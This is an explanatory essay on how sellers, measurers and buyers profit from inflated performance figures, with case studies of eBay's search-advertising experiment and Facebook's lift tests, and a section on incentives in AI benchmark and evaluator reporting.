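# When evaluators and the evaluated both profit from inflated performance numbers: digital advertising and AI evaluation

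## Who gains from a high number, and who pays for it

Buyers use performance numbers to judge how well a product works, such as the sales that followed an advertising campaign or the share of test problems that an AI model solved. They can rarely check these numbers themselves, so they rely on the seller or on a measurement firm, which may also profit when the numbers are high. Newspaper advertising had this problem more than a century ago. *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (Gordon, Jerath and colleagues, 2019) reports that the first newspaper advertising agent represented advertisers but took commissions from publishers, and that numerous media outlets have overstated their circulation to charge more for advertisements. Online advertising has the same problem on a far larger scale. Its American revenue reached $246.9 billion in 2024, according to industry figures in marketing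 professor Kenneth Wilbur's teaching notes (*Advertising Measurement*, 2026). AI developers now promote their models with test scores, and some of the same incentives apply.

Suppose a town insulates its schools. The seller is the insulation company, which promises to cut heating bills by 30%. The measurer is a surveyor, who compares the bills before and after the work and certifies the saving. The buying team is one person, the council's buildings manager, who chose the company and must defend that choice at the next budget. The final payer is the taxpayer, who bears the loss if the real saving is half the certified figure. If the insulation company also picks and pays the surveyor, as companies commonly pay their own auditors, the surveyor has a reason to overstate the saving.

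Sceptical buyers are the usual safeguard against sellers who exaggerate. A householder who insulates her own roof reads her own gas bill, and if it hasn't fallen, a certificate won't satisfy her. But an organisation has to rely on its staff to be sceptical on its behalf. Economists call the party who delegates the principal and the party who acts for it the agent. A principal-agent problem arises when the agent knows more than the principal and wants something different. The buildings manager knows more about the boilers than any taxpayer does, and she wants the certificate to show 30% because the council will judge her by it.

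Rao and Simonov (2018), in *Firms' Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices*, describe the same conflict inside companies that advertise. Marketing managers both spend the advertising budget and evaluate the spending. An experiment that uncovers waste helps the company, but it can reveal the managers' past mistakes and shrink their budgets. A chief financial officer has a clearer reason to want the truth. Rao and Simonov also looked at firms whose advertising on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had abruptly started or stopped, which gave each firm a free, rough before-and-after test. The size of the effect a firm could have found in its own data did not predict whether it kept advertising. A principal-agent problem would produce this result, but so would inattention, as Rao and Simonov acknowledge, and their data cannot separate the two.

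### What advertisers count

The incremental effect of an advertisement is the sales that would not have happened without it. Nobody can watch the same customer both see and not see an advertisement, so advertisers have to estimate this effect. Many instead use attribution, a rule that credits a sale to advertisements the buyer saw or clicked. The "last click" rule gives all the credit to the last advertisement the buyer clicked. Another rule, which Lewis, Rao and Reiley quote in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, gives 40% each to the first and last advertisements and splits the remaining 20% among those in between. Such rules divide the credit for a sale among advertisements even if the customer would have bought without seeing any.

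A holdout test measures an advertisement's effect on purchases by withholding it from a randomly chosen group and comparing that group's purchases with everyone else's. Because the groups are random, the advertisement caused any difference too large to be explained by chance.

Return on investment (ROI) is gain minus cost, divided by cost. Return on ad spend (ROAS) is credited revenue divided by advertising cost. Wilbur gives a second formula, also in use, that subtracts the cost from the revenue before dividing, so a campaign credited with $1.50 for every dollar spent can have a ROAS of 1.5 or 0.5. Incremental ROAS counts only the revenue that the advertising caused.

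Lewis and colleagues work through a campaign with figures typical of retail experiments at Yahoo. The advertising costs 14 cents per customer and aims to raise average spending over two weeks by 5%, from $7 to $7.35. Half of the extra 35 cents is margin, so the retailer gains 17.5 cents for each 14 cents spent, an ROI of 25%, which most retailers would be happy with. But purchases vary enormously between customers, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of $75. A holdout test on 2 million people, split evenly, would detect the effect about 95% of the time, while a test on 200,000 would detect it only 26% of the time.

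Real experiments are often no more precise. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) covers 25 large advertising experiments. The median confidence interval for ROI, the range of values compatible with the data, was more than 100 percentage points wide.

### The manager's sum

In this invented example, a company sells a software subscription that costs almost nothing to supply, so its revenue is effectively its gain. One advertising channel costs $10 million a year and actually brings in $8 million, but the report credits it with $15 million. The reported ROI is 50%, while the true ROI is minus 20% and the owners lose $2 million a year.

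The channel's manager suspects this. If the budget survives, she gains $50,000 in pay, which she keeps whatever happens later. If somebody exposes the error, she loses $400,000 in salary and prospects. Her expected gain from staying silent, which doesn't include the owners' $2 million, is $50,000 − *p* × $400,000, where *p* is the probability of exposure. It is positive as long as *p* is below 12.5%.

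The seller and the measurer can do the same calculation. Suppose the advertising platform makes $3 million in profit from the channel, and the measurer is an agency that earns 5% of the spending. If the error came out, the platform would lose $12 million in refunds and departing customers, and the agency would lose other clients.

| Party | Gain if the budget survives | Loss if the error comes out | Silence pays while the chance of exposure is below |
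|---|---|---|---|
| Seller (platform) | $3,000,000 | $12,000,000 | 25% |
| Measurer (agency) | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | 20% |
| Buying team (manager) | $50,000 | $400,000 | 12.5% |
| Final payer (owners) | none: they lose $2,000,000 a year | none: the losses can stop | never |

Different assumptions would change the thresholds, but the first three parties would still gain if the budget survived. The agency's contract is also plausible. Wilbur reports that agencies' pay usually depends on how much the client spends, not on incremental sales, and Gordon and colleagues report that many marketers ask agencies to evaluate their own performance.

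In real companies, silence is more attractive than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, the manager partly controls *p*, because she would usually be the one to order a holdout test. Second, the 12.5% threshold applies only if she can speak up at no cost, as a newcomer to the job perhaps could. A manager who presented the $15 million figure last year exposes herself by correcting it. If the correction costs her the same $400,000, silence is the better choice for her whatever the chance of exposure.

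Even a test may not show whether the channel loses money. An interval 100 points wide, centred on the true ROI of minus 20%, runs from minus 70% to plus 30%. That range excludes the reported 50% but includes positive returns, so the manager could still honestly defend the budget.

No one here has to lie, and everyone who handles the figure may believe it. The platform applied its published attribution rule, and $15 million of sales did follow a click. The agency passed that figure on. In Wilbur's outline of the process, the finance chief asks the marketing chief for proof that advertising works, the marketing chief asks the agencies, the platforms and the marketing team, and what they supply goes back up to finance.

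Evidence from television suggests that companies can overspend on advertising for years when they rely on figures like these. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, estimated the returns for 288 brands of packaged consumer goods. For more than 80% of the brands, advertising in a given week lost money at the margin, and only a third made money on their advertising as a whole (the estimates are uncertain enough that more might do so if they advertised less). From their conversations with managers, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman think several causes may contribute. Managers may fear for their careers if the advertising proves unprofitable, may not want the work of improving it, or may have believed analyses that were wrong.

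### Four ways a number rises

People sometimes inflate a number by counting results that would have happened anyway. The school surveyor does this if the winter before the insulation was cold and the one after it was mild. Advertisers do it when they target people who are about to buy. Lewis and colleagues describe a one-day campaign on Yahoo's front page that appeared to double searches for the brand among people who saw the advertisement. But a randomly chosen group who saw an unrelated advertisement also searched for the brand far more than usual, because people who are online enough to see an advertisement do more of everything online that day. The campaign actually increased searches by 5.1%. A company makes the same mistake if it credits an AI coding tool with every line its programmers wrote with the tool's help, including lines they would have written without it.

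*Choosing a generous definition.* The surveyor might count only school days, when the heating is on. Rao and Simonov give an advertising example, calibrated to realistic prices. A click on a search advertisement generally costs about 80 cents, but only 6 cents when the person has searched for the company's own name, and most of those people were already going to its website. If own-name searches make up a fifth of all searches, the average cost per click drops to 32 cents. The report's figures are all correct, but they make search advertising look like a bargain beside other media, even though the clicks that might bring in new customers still cost 80 cents.

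*Reporting the best of several tries* inflates the result, because the best try is partly luck. If the surveyor checks the bills month by month and certifies the best month, the certificate reflects luck as well as insulation, and more so the more months there are to choose from. Wilbur imagines an analyst who compares 1,000 possible causes with 10 customer outcomes, all of it random noise. About 500 of the 10,000 correlations will still pass the usual test of statistical significance. Similarly, if an AI model's true score is 70 and chance moves each run up or down with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten runs will average about 73 with no improvement in the model.

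*Leaving out bad results.* The surveyor averages over all the schools except the two where the bills went up. Research on television advertising seems to have made the same mistake unintentionally. Earlier surveys of published studies estimated that 1% more advertising raised sales by over 0.15% in the long run, whereas Shapiro and colleagues found an average of 0.023%. Chicago Booth's *Digital Ads Are Getting Smarter. Are Advertisers?* reports that their average came much closer to the published one when they kept only the brands with a positive and statistically significant effect. Each published study may have been honest, but studies with disappointing results may not have been published.

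### The terms of AI evaluation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI models. A leaderboard publicly ranks models by benchmark score or by users' votes. A system card is a document that a model's developer, who is also its seller, writes and publishes with the model to report its tests and safeguards.

A third-party evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests the developer's models, whoever pays for the work. Usage varies. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, reserves "third-party" for independent testers and calls evaluators under contract to the developer "second-party". The narrower usage is helpful because it distinguishes evaluators the developer pays from those it doesn't.

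Besides money, an evaluator can want access from a developer. Testing the most advanced models requires it, often before release, and the developer decides whether to grant it. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provides for outside evaluation of dangerous capabilities if the company judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside testing has used external interfaces, which reveal little about risks inside the developer's own systems. Even an unpaid evaluator who hopes for an invitation next year risks losing it by writing a harsh report.

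The four roles fit AI less neatly than they fit advertising. They fit well when a company buys an AI tool, since the developer sells it, a benchmark maker or leaderboard operator measures it, a technology team chooses it and the company's owners pay for it. But when a safety evaluation is inflated, the public may bear the losses, and most of them bought nothing and have no buying team to act for them.

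### Conflict of interest, fraud and biased methods

An adviser or measurer who stands to gain from one answer has a conflict of interest, but that answer may still be right. In the laboratory experiments of *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), advisers who had a reason to mislead their clients showed little self-serving bias when they could build a reputation and clients used it. Disclosing the conflict may not help, since earlier experiments on one-off dealings found that disclosure made the advice worse. Reputation protects clients who can eventually tell good advice from bad, but many advertising clients can't, because the intervals are 100 points wide.

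Fraud requires deliberate deception. Wilbur teaches the case of Honey, a browser extension that PayPal owns, as an example of attribution fraud. Honey substituted its own codes for the ones that credited influencers with sales, and so took their commissions. To establish fraud, an investigator needs evidence of what people knew and intended, not just a wrong number.

A biased method errs in a consistent direction, whatever its user intends, and that direction need not suit the seller. Lewis and colleagues describe an experiment with 1.6 million customers of a North American retailer. Comparison with a holdout group suggested that advertising on Yahoo raised sales by nearly 5%, though the estimate was too noisy to rule out zero. The researchers then ignored the holdout group and compared people who had seen the advertisements with people who hadn't, a method then common in the industry. The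 apparent effect was now negative and three times as large, because heavy users of Yahoo saw more of the advertisements and happened to buy less at that retailer.

A conflict of interest can still matter when the method errs in both directions, because people check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. A platform will look for a mistake if its advertisements appear to drive customers away. If they appear to double searches for the brand, both the platform and the client's marketing manager have much less reason to look.

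## eBay's search advertising: a reported profit that was a loss

eBay, the online marketplace, had reason to doubt its search advertising years before anyone there tested it properly. In June 2007, around the time of a quarrel with Google, it temporarily stopped buying advertisements on the search engine. Its chief executive, Meg Whitman, said the pause had no effect on the quarter's finances, according to Fortune's *Blasphemy at eBay* (2007). eBay went back to buying them anyway. By 2011 it was spending about $1 billion a year on marketing, more than half of it online.

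A page of search results mixes paid links with free ones. Advertisers bid for the paid links, which usually sit at the top, and pay only when somebody clicks. eBay bid on more than 100 million words and phrases, such as "cell phone" and "used gibson les paul", and on its own name. Someone who searched for "ebay shoes" typically saw a paid link to eBay above a free link to the same site.

Search engines sold the ads, eBay's marketing department bought them, an outside consultancy measured their results, and eBay's shareholders ultimately paid.

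Steven Tadelis, an economist at Berkeley, joined eBay in August 2011 to lead a team of economists, and a director asked him to check the consultancy's methods. By his account, the consultants simply compared weekly advertising spending with weekly sales. They reported that advertisements on searches for eBay's own name were its most successful, earning at least $12.28 for every dollar spent. Tadelis thought this was fanciful, because people who search for eBay are already on their way there. When he asked how the consultants separated those people from customers the advertisements had won, they cited "proprietary transformation functions" and then Lagrange multipliers, a method for finding the best choice under a constraint, which doesn't distinguish cause from correlation. Tadelis, who used to teach Lagrange multipliers, asked what the consultants were maximising and under which constraints.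 The head of the firm replied that the line was breaking up, although Tadelis was on a landline.

He proposed stopping the advertisements for a while to see what happened. Nobody at eBay took up the idea, and the consultants' next meeting with the marketing staff went ahead without him. The test came about by accident, when one of the marketing teams stopped advertising on searches for eBay's name on Yahoo and Microsoft to press the two companies for better terms.

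### Searches for eBay's own name

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2014) reports that clicks to eBay from Microsoft's MSN fell by 5.6% after eBay stopped advertising on its own name there in March 2012. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because shopping is seasonal. The economists therefore compared MSN traffic with traffic from Google, where eBay was still advertising on its name. By that comparison, eBay kept 99.5% of its clicks, because people used the free link instead.

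The 99.5% is a share of all clicks, including those that had always been free. The missing 0.5% was about 1.5% of the clicks eBay had been paying for. The estimate has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the true loss could have been 4% of all clicks, or a little over a tenth of the paid ones.

In Rao and Simonov's example, a click on an ad for a company's own name costs 6 cents. If only 1.5% of those clicks are visits the company would otherwise have missed, each extra visit costs $4. At the pessimistic end of the range, an extra visit would cost about 50 cents, which might be worth paying, so one test on MSN was not enough to show whether the ads were worth buying. eBay repeated the test on Google in July 2012, and traffic from Google fell by 3%, but there was no comparison group to account for seasonal changes. In January 2013, eBay stopped advertising on its name in eight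 of Germany's 16 states, chosen at random. Revenue showed no measurable change, although 16 states are too few to estimate the effect precisely.

Tadelis took the first results to the finance chief of eBay North America, who conceded that the economists were right and asked what to do next. The economists now had permission to run a much bigger experiment.

### Sixty days without advertisements

Ads on searches for the word "eBay" were the easiest to question. But someone who searches for a used guitar may not be thinking of eBay, and might never reach the site without an ad. Tadelis has said his team had no idea what a test of ads on these searches would show.

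Google had recently started letting advertisers set their bids by region, which made a holdout test possible across the 210 media markets of the United States. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Supplement to “Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness”*, report that they picked 133 markets at random and divided them into groups of 68 and 65 whose sales had moved together in the past. A coin flip decided which group would lose its advertisements. For 60 days, eBay bought Google advertising in the group of 68 only on searches that contained its own name. Those markets accounted for about 30% of its American traffic, and the marketing department expected their sales to fall by at least 5%.

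eBay credited a sale to advertising if the buyer had clicked a paid Google link in the previous 24 hours. In the 68 markets, these credited sales fell by more than 72%. (Some remained because Google and eBay could not always tell where a buyer was.) But total sales hardly changed, so most of the sales that eBay had been crediting to its advertisements still happened without them. Blake and colleagues estimate that the advertising raised sales by 0.66%, with a 95% interval from about −0.4% to 1.7%.

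The average combines people the advertisements influenced with people they barely influenced. The advertisements brought in new users and increased purchases by people who had bought only once or twice in the previous year. The effect was close to zero for people who had bought three or more times in that year and for those who had bought something in the past two months. It was large for people who had bought nothing for over a year.

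But eBay spent most of the money on regular customers. People who bought more than 50 times a year still came through a paid link for 4% of their purchases, and eBay paid for each click. Tadelis told the NZ Herald that the advertisements were "extremely profitable" among people who had never used eBay, but that for each of them there were dozens who were going there anyway.

### The return on $51 million

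To turn the sales effect into a return on investment, Blake and colleagues divide the extra revenue by the extra spending and subtract one. eBay's revenue is a nearly constant share of the sales on its site, so the two rise and fall by about the same percentage. Let *R* be revenue with the advertisements running, *S* the amount spent on them, and *β* the proportion by which they raise revenue. Without them, revenue would have been *R*/(1 + *β*). The advertisements therefore add *β*/(1 + *β*) × *R*, and

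ROI ≈ *β*/(1 + *β*) × *R*/*S* − 1.

eBay would not let the economists publish its regional revenue and spending, so they took both figures from public sources. American revenue was $2,880.64 million, worked out from the company's accounts. Spending was $51 million, which is twelve times a monthly figure of $4.25 million that had become public. Revenue was thus about 56.5 times spending.

The result then depends on *β*. Industry analysts commonly estimated it by regression, fitting a line to past spending and revenue. In eBay's data, revenue was about 9% higher where spending was 10% higher. Scaling this up to the difference between full advertising and almost none gives a *β* of 3.106. Controlling for differences between markets and dates lowers the estimate to 0.442, while the experiment gives 0.00659.

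| Method | *β* | Share of revenue credited to advertising, *β*/(1 + *β*) | ROI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple regression | 3.106 | 75.6% | 4,173% |
| Regression with controls | 0.442 | 30.7% | 1,632% |
| Experiment | 0.00659 | 0.65% | −63% |

For the experiment, the return is 0.00655 × 56.5 − 1, or about −63%. eBay spent $51 million to gain about $19 million. The formula is a good approximation only when *β* is small, so the 4,173% is imprecise as well as wrong, but a method that attributes three-quarters of eBay's revenue to search advertising has clearly failed.

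The regressions fail because advertisers pay by the click. When more people want to buy guitars, more of them click on eBay's advertisements and more of them buy guitars, so spending and sales rise together even if the advertisements do nothing. Controlling for the market and the date removes only part of this correlation.

The 95% interval for the experimental ROI runs from −124% to −3%. A return below −100% would mean that the advertising reduced revenue, which seems unlikely, but the data don't rule it out. To break even, the advertisements needed to raise sales by 1.8%, just above the top of the range for the sales effect. The experiment therefore narrowly establishes a loss, even though the sales effect is too small to distinguish from zero.

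eBay did not believe it was earning 4,173%. Tadelis says the company thought it got back about $1.50 for each dollar, a profit of 50 cents, when it was actually losing more than 60.

The true loss may have been larger. After the experiment, eBay's president cut the paid-search budget by $100 million a year. That is about twice the public estimate of American spending, so either the estimate was too low or much of the cut fell on other countries. At $100 million of spending, the same formula gives an ROI of −81%. In their supplement, Blake and colleagues also estimate the return using dollar costs and revenue in each market instead of the public figures, and find that each dollar of advertising brought in 20 cents, an ROI of −80%.

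### Who preferred the larger number

eBay's own economists found the error, and a finance chief acted on it. The marketing department had its budget to protect, and teams for television, print and digital advertising compete for shares of the money.

The finance side next asked Tadelis to examine affiliate advertising, in which bloggers and influencers earn commission for linking to a company's products. The director in charge agreed to help but warned that he wouldn't believe the results if they looked as bad as those for search. Tadelis was shocked, but later said he had come to feel some sympathy for him. The director had built a career on this work and couldn't check the statistics himself, so he had to decide whether to trust his own experience or an academic's equations.

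Blake and colleagues write that advertising firms, publishers and even analytics consultants all benefit from larger advertising budgets, which biased methods help to justify. Tadelis has since described advertisers as alone on one side of a fence, with publishers, ad makers and analysts on the other, none of whom has any reason to open "this Pandora's box". David Reiley, who led the economics team at Yahoo, said that bad methods please the publisher, the agency and even the advertiser's own staff, both the person who bought the advertising and that person's boss.

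Google's published advice had the same flaw as the consultants' method. On its help page in March 2013, Google told advertisers to calculate ROI from the revenue of sales made through its ads, which meant every sale that followed a click.

eBay was not a neutral party either. Tadelis and Nosko did the research as its employees, and Quartz's *Are search ads a waste of money* notes its reputation for an occasionally combative relationship with Google. A customer who wants lower prices has a motive to say that the product doesn't work. Still, eBay cut its own advertising on the strength of the results, which would have been an expensive bluff.

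### Google's 89%

Google researchers Chan, Yuan and colleagues had already published a far more flattering figure in *Incremental Clicks Impact Of Search Advertising*. They studied 446 cases from late 2010 and early 2011 in which companies had paused their search advertising, and concluded that 89% of paid clicks were incremental, meaning that free links did not replace them when the ads stopped. In their example, an advertiser gets 400 free and 300 paid clicks a month, then 500 free clicks a month after it stops advertising. Free links have replaced 100 of the paid clicks, so the other 200, or 67%, were incremental.

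The companies chose when to pause their ads, so the tests were not randomised, and the researchers used a statistical model to predict the clicks the companies would have had without the pause. The study also leaves out people who reached a website without going through a search page, such as by typing its address. The average also combines very different situations. *Impact of Organic Ranking on Ad Click Incrementality* (Chan and Van Alstine, 2012) found that 96% of paid clicks were incremental when the advertiser's free link ranked fifth or lower, but only 50% when it ranked first, as eBay's would in a search for its name.

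More importantly, extra clicks don't necessarily mean extra sales, and Chan and colleagues say they have no estimate of incremental sales. In eBay's 60-day test, the net loss of clicks was 58% of the paid clicks that disappeared, so by Google's measure more than half of its paid clicks were incremental, yet its sales barely changed. One shopper may go back and forth between Google and eBay several times in a sitting, and can click less often but still buy the guitar.

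They do offer a rule for deciding whether to advertise. If free and paid clicks are worth the same, the profit margin on a paid click must exceed the share of paid clicks that free links would replace. eBay's free links would have replaced 42%, so by this rule it should have bought any click that cost less than 58% of its value. If eBay had judged from the sales that followed that each click was worth $1, and had paid 50 cents, it would have kept buying under the rule. The rule is right only if the extra clicks are worth as much as the rest, and eBay's were worth much less.

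Chan and colleagues describe a randomised experiment as more rigorous and say many advertisers avoid one because of the cost and the revenue they might lose. Google's follow-up recommends such experiments. Reporting the 89% was therefore not dishonest, but an advertiser who remembered only that figure would have missed both the caveat and the recommendation.

### Would other advertisers find the same?

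People in the search-advertising business replied that eBay was bad at it. Larry Kim, founder of the advertising-software firm WordStream, told Quartz that eBay's use of paid search was "among the worst in the business", and critics passed around examples of eBay advertisements that should never have run. Another marketer told Quartz that eBay had since fixed the problem. The criticism is partly fair for ordinary searches, because the experiment measured the campaign eBay ran, not the best one it could have run. It matters little for searches for "eBay", where the free link was enough to bring people to the site.

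A better objection is that 60 days is too short. In Search Engine Land's *eBay’s “Paid Search Is Ineffective” Study Gains Buzz And Skeptics, Again*, Matt Ackley, who oversaw eBay's 2007 pause, complains that the economists overlook the value of search advertising in attracting new customers. The economists measured new customers separately, but they acknowledge that they did not measure how much those customers spent in later years. Based on the public figures, later purchases would have had to bring in another $32 million for each year of advertising to cover the loss. Some new users probably became regular buyers. But most of the advertising money went on people who were already regular buyers, and it is hard to see what long-term benefit eBay got from paying for their clicks.

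A more important objection, raised in MediaPost's *Three reasons why eBay is wrong about paid search*, is that eBay has few direct competitors who might buy advertisements on its name. Blake and colleagues describe this kind of bidding as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Two companies would save money if neither bought advertisements on brand names, but each is tempted to take some of the other's traffic, so both pay the search engine. Blake and colleagues saw no rivals start buying advertisements on eBay's name after eBay stopped.

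Nosko later worked with Simonov and Rao on experiments covering thousands of brands on Bing. Their paper, *Competition and Crowd-Out for Brand Keywords in Sponsored Search* (2018), found that advertising on one's own name had an effect of only 1% to 4% when no competitor was present, and less for larger brands. But when competitors advertised on a company's name and the company did not, they took 18% to 42% of its clicks, and defensive advertising was well worth the money.

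Edmunds.com, an American car website, got a very different result from eBay's. *A Large-Scale Field Experiment to Evaluate the Effectiveness of Paid Search Advertising* (Coviello, Gneezy and Goette, 2017) reports that the site lost more than half of its paid traffic when it stopped advertising on its own name. It stopped the advertisements in 105 randomly chosen markets, out of 210 in the United States, in the second half of 2015 (VoxEU, *An experiment to estimate the effectiveness of branded search ads*). In markets that had relied heavily on them, the loss was about 72%. The researchers think the missing visitors probably went to competitors who had bid on "Edmunds", but they can't fully explain why their result differs from eBay's.

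The Edmunds.com study is a well-designed counterexample, but it measures traffic, so it has the same weakness as Google's 89% figure. Simonov and Hill (2021), in *Competitive Advertising on Brand Search*, found that rivals on Bing took 6% to 15% of a brand's traffic when its ad lost the top position, but few of those clicks led to an immediate purchase or other response. Some of those people had presumably clicked the wrong link. A company that counts every lost visitor as a lost customer will overstate the value of its advertising.

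Blake and colleagues acknowledge that there is less reason to expect eBay's result for little-known businesses. People don't search by name for a shop they have never heard of, and its free link may be many pages down. In *Effectiveness of Paid Search Advertising*, Dai and Luca (2016) gave three months of advertising on the review site Yelp to more than 7,000 restaurants, chosen at random from about 18,000. The advertising increased visits to the restaurants' Yelp pages. This fits the pattern among eBay's own customers, where the advertisements worked on people who didn't know the site well. Again, though, an increase in page visits doesn't show that the restaurants sold more meals.

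### What other companies did with the news

eBay's findings received unusual publicity for an economics paper. The *Harvard Business Review* covered them in March 2013, and the BBC and *The Economist* followed. Tadelis remembers a good deal of talk online that eBay didn't know what it was doing, with no data to support it.

Rao and Simonov used data from Bing to see how companies responded to eBay's result. They compared 395 firms that, like eBay, rarely faced competing advertisements on their own names with 145 that usually did. The first group cut its advertising on those names by about 11% relative to the second, almost entirely because some firms stopped altogether. Firms whose rivals tended to start advertising on their names when they stopped were, sensibly, less likely to react. But the more prominent firms, for whom eBay's result was most relevant, reacted no more than the rest.

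A firm that wasn't sure whether it resembled eBay could easily have found out by pausing its advertisements through the ordinary bidding screen and counting its visitors. Rao and Simonov searched the data for the abrupt changes in advertising that such a test would cause. About 2% of firms made such a change in an average week, and publicity about eBay's results did not raise that rate.

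## Advertising platforms that report their own results

eBay's inflated figure came from an outside consultancy. Many advertisers get their results from the platform that sold them the advertising, so the seller is also the measurer. The platform often decides who sees the advertisements as well. Websites auction off each space while the page loads, far too fast for a person to bid, so the advertiser sets a goal, such as purchases, and leaves the bidding to software. If the platform earns more when more sales are credited to it, the software will look for people whose purchases it can take credit for.

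### Why a platform prefers people who were going to buy

Suppose a shoe shop makes $30 on each sale before advertising costs, and pays a platform $5 for every sale to somebody who saw its advertisement. The platform can show the advertisement to 1,000 people. It could choose regular customers, 10% of whom would buy without seeing it and 10.5% after seeing it, or newcomers, 1% of whom would buy without seeing it and 3% after seeing it.

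| Who sees the advertisement | Credited sales | Platform's fee | Extra sales | Shop's gain after the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular customers | 105 | $525 | 5 | −$375 |
| Newcomers | 30 | $150 | 20 | $450 |

The advertisement produces four times as many extra sales among newcomers, but the platform earns three and a half times as much from regular customers and can report 105 sales to the shop instead of 30. Nobody at the platform has to plan this, because software that maximises credited sales will learn to bid more for people who recently looked at shoes, who tend to buy them.

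The shop might respond by paying less per credited sale, to allow for the sales it would have made anyway. At about $1.43 per sale, it would break even on its regular customers. But the lower rate would cut the platform's fees for regulars and newcomers in the same proportion, so the platform would still prefer the regulars and the shop would still not reach the newcomers.

Paying for views instead of sales doesn't solve the problem either, if the advertiser bases its bids on the sales that followed earlier views. *Attribution and Compensation Design in Online Advertising* (Huang, 2024) gives an example with two equally large groups of users. Everyone in group A will buy with or without the advertisement. Nobody in group B will buy without it, but half will if they see it. The advertiser can't tell the groups apart, and it bids $4 multiplied by the share of viewers who bought last time. A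 publisher (a website that sells advertising space) that shows the advertisement only to group A will get a bid of $4 next time. If it shows the advertisement to both groups, it will get $3. If it shows the advertisement only to group B, the only group the advertisement influences, it will get $2, the same as if it had shown the advertisement to nobody.

### A campaign aimed at past visitors

The platform's preference is harmless if the people most likely to buy also respond most to advertising. If 15% of the shop's regulars bought after seeing the advertisement, instead of 10.5%, the shop would gain $750 by advertising to them, more than it gains from newcomers. The shop and the platform would then want the same audience.

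Frick, Belo and Telang (2023), in *Incentive Misalignments in Programmatic Advertising*, derive this condition from a theoretical model and test it in a randomised field experiment on 208,538 consumers. The campaign used retargeting, which shows a firm's advertisements on other websites to people who have visited its own. The platform's contract rewarded it for targeting people who were more likely to purchase, and it did so. Frick and colleagues found no evidence that the advertisements worked better on those people. They estimate that the platform's bidding reduced the firm's profit by more than others gained.

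This was one campaign, and even an experiment this large can miss a modest difference in how likely and unlikely buyers respond to ads. The problem should also be worst in retargeting, because everyone in the audience has already shown some interest and the platform has their browsing history. Still, if likely buyers respond no better than anyone else, the firm has no reason to bid more for them.

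Frick and colleagues propose that the firm restrict whom the platform may target. The firm would estimate each consumer's chance of buying without the advertisement and how much the advertisement would raise it, then let the platform bid only for consumers for whom the advertisement should pay for itself. The shoe shop would take its regular customers off the list, and the software could keep maximizing credited sales among everyone else. But the firm needs a holdout test to make these estimates, and most firms that rely on the platform's figures have never run one. Estimates for individuals are also much less precise than an average for the whole campaign.

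### What Facebook's data could not correct

Without a holdout test, an advertiser can try to correct the figures statistically by comparing people who saw the advertisement with similar people who didn't. This works only if the comparison accounts for everything that influenced who saw it, which is hard on Facebook. Facebook ranks competing advertisements by the advertiser's bid, the advertisement's quality and Facebook's prediction of whether the user will do what the advertiser wants. So if two people have the same age, sex and interests, the one who seems about to buy is more likely to see the advertisement.

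Researchers can use Facebook's own randomised tests to check how well the corrections work. Its testing product, Conversion Lift, splits the advertiser's audience at random. Whenever the advertiser wins an auction for somebody in the control group, Facebook shows the runner-up's advertisement instead, which is what that person would have seen without the campaign. This holdout test gives researchers the true effect, and they can then see how close the statistical methods come to it without using the control group.

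*A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) did this for 15 American campaigns from 2015. In half of them, the statistical methods got the percentage increase in purchases wrong by a factor of three. Most of the errors were overestimates, though some estimates were far too low. The researchers also worked out how much better their data would need to be. For some campaigns, the missing information would have to explain more than all the user data they had recorded.

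*Close Enough* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tried using more data. It analysed 663 randomised comparisons from late 2019 and early 2020, with a median of over 7 million users each. The data included more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, among them Facebook's own predictions of how that user would respond. The paper used two methods. Matching compares people who saw the advertisement with people who didn't but had a similar estimated probability of seeing it. Double machine learning also trains a second model to predict who will buy, and combines the two sets of predictions.

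The results below are median lifts. Lift is the percentage by which an advertisement raised an outcome among the people who saw it, compared with what they would have done without it.

| Outcome | Randomised test | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding a product to the basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
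| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Suppose a $10,000 campaign has the median lifts for final steps, and 1,050 people saw the advertisement and bought. According to the randomised test, 1,000 of them would have bought anyway, so the 50 extra customers cost $200 each. Double machine learning would estimate about 203 extra customers, at $49 each, and matching would estimate about 410, at $24 each. An attribution rule that credited the advertisement with every buyer who had seen it would count all 1,050, at less than $10 each. The statistical methods are closer to the test result, but a retailer that makes $60 from each new customer and relies on double machine learning would think it was earning $11 per customer when it was losing $140.

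These are medians, and some individual estimates were close. But in about three-quarters of cases, the machine-learning estimate differed from the randomised result by more than chance would explain, as did the matching estimate in 89%. Both methods did worse when a campaign targeted people who had probably dealt with the advertiser before. That fits Frick and colleagues' concern about retargeting, since many of those people would have bought anyway.

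Gordon and colleagues think the data are a bigger problem than the models. To work out why one person saw an advertisement and another didn't, they would need to know which auctions the advertisement entered, which it won, and whether each person then scrolled far enough to see it. Facebook probably runs billions of auctions a day, and platforms don't usually keep all these details. Advertisers and the measurement firms they hire generally have less data than the researchers did, so there is little reason to expect their estimates to be more accurate.

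None of this shows that Facebook set out to mislead anyone. Its employees co-wrote both papers, and it offers Conversion Lift at no extra charge, which gives advertisers a much more accurate estimate than they would get without it. The advertising often worked, too, since about 60% of the randomised results for final steps were statistically distinguishable from zero.

However, the advertiser depends on Facebook to count the sales, and even a randomised test can't correct a mistake in that count. In November 2020, Facebook disclosed that a bug in its testing system had given advertisers incorrect results for about a year. Gordon and colleagues avoided the error because they took their data from an earlier stage of Facebook's system. Ordinary advertisers have no access to that stage.

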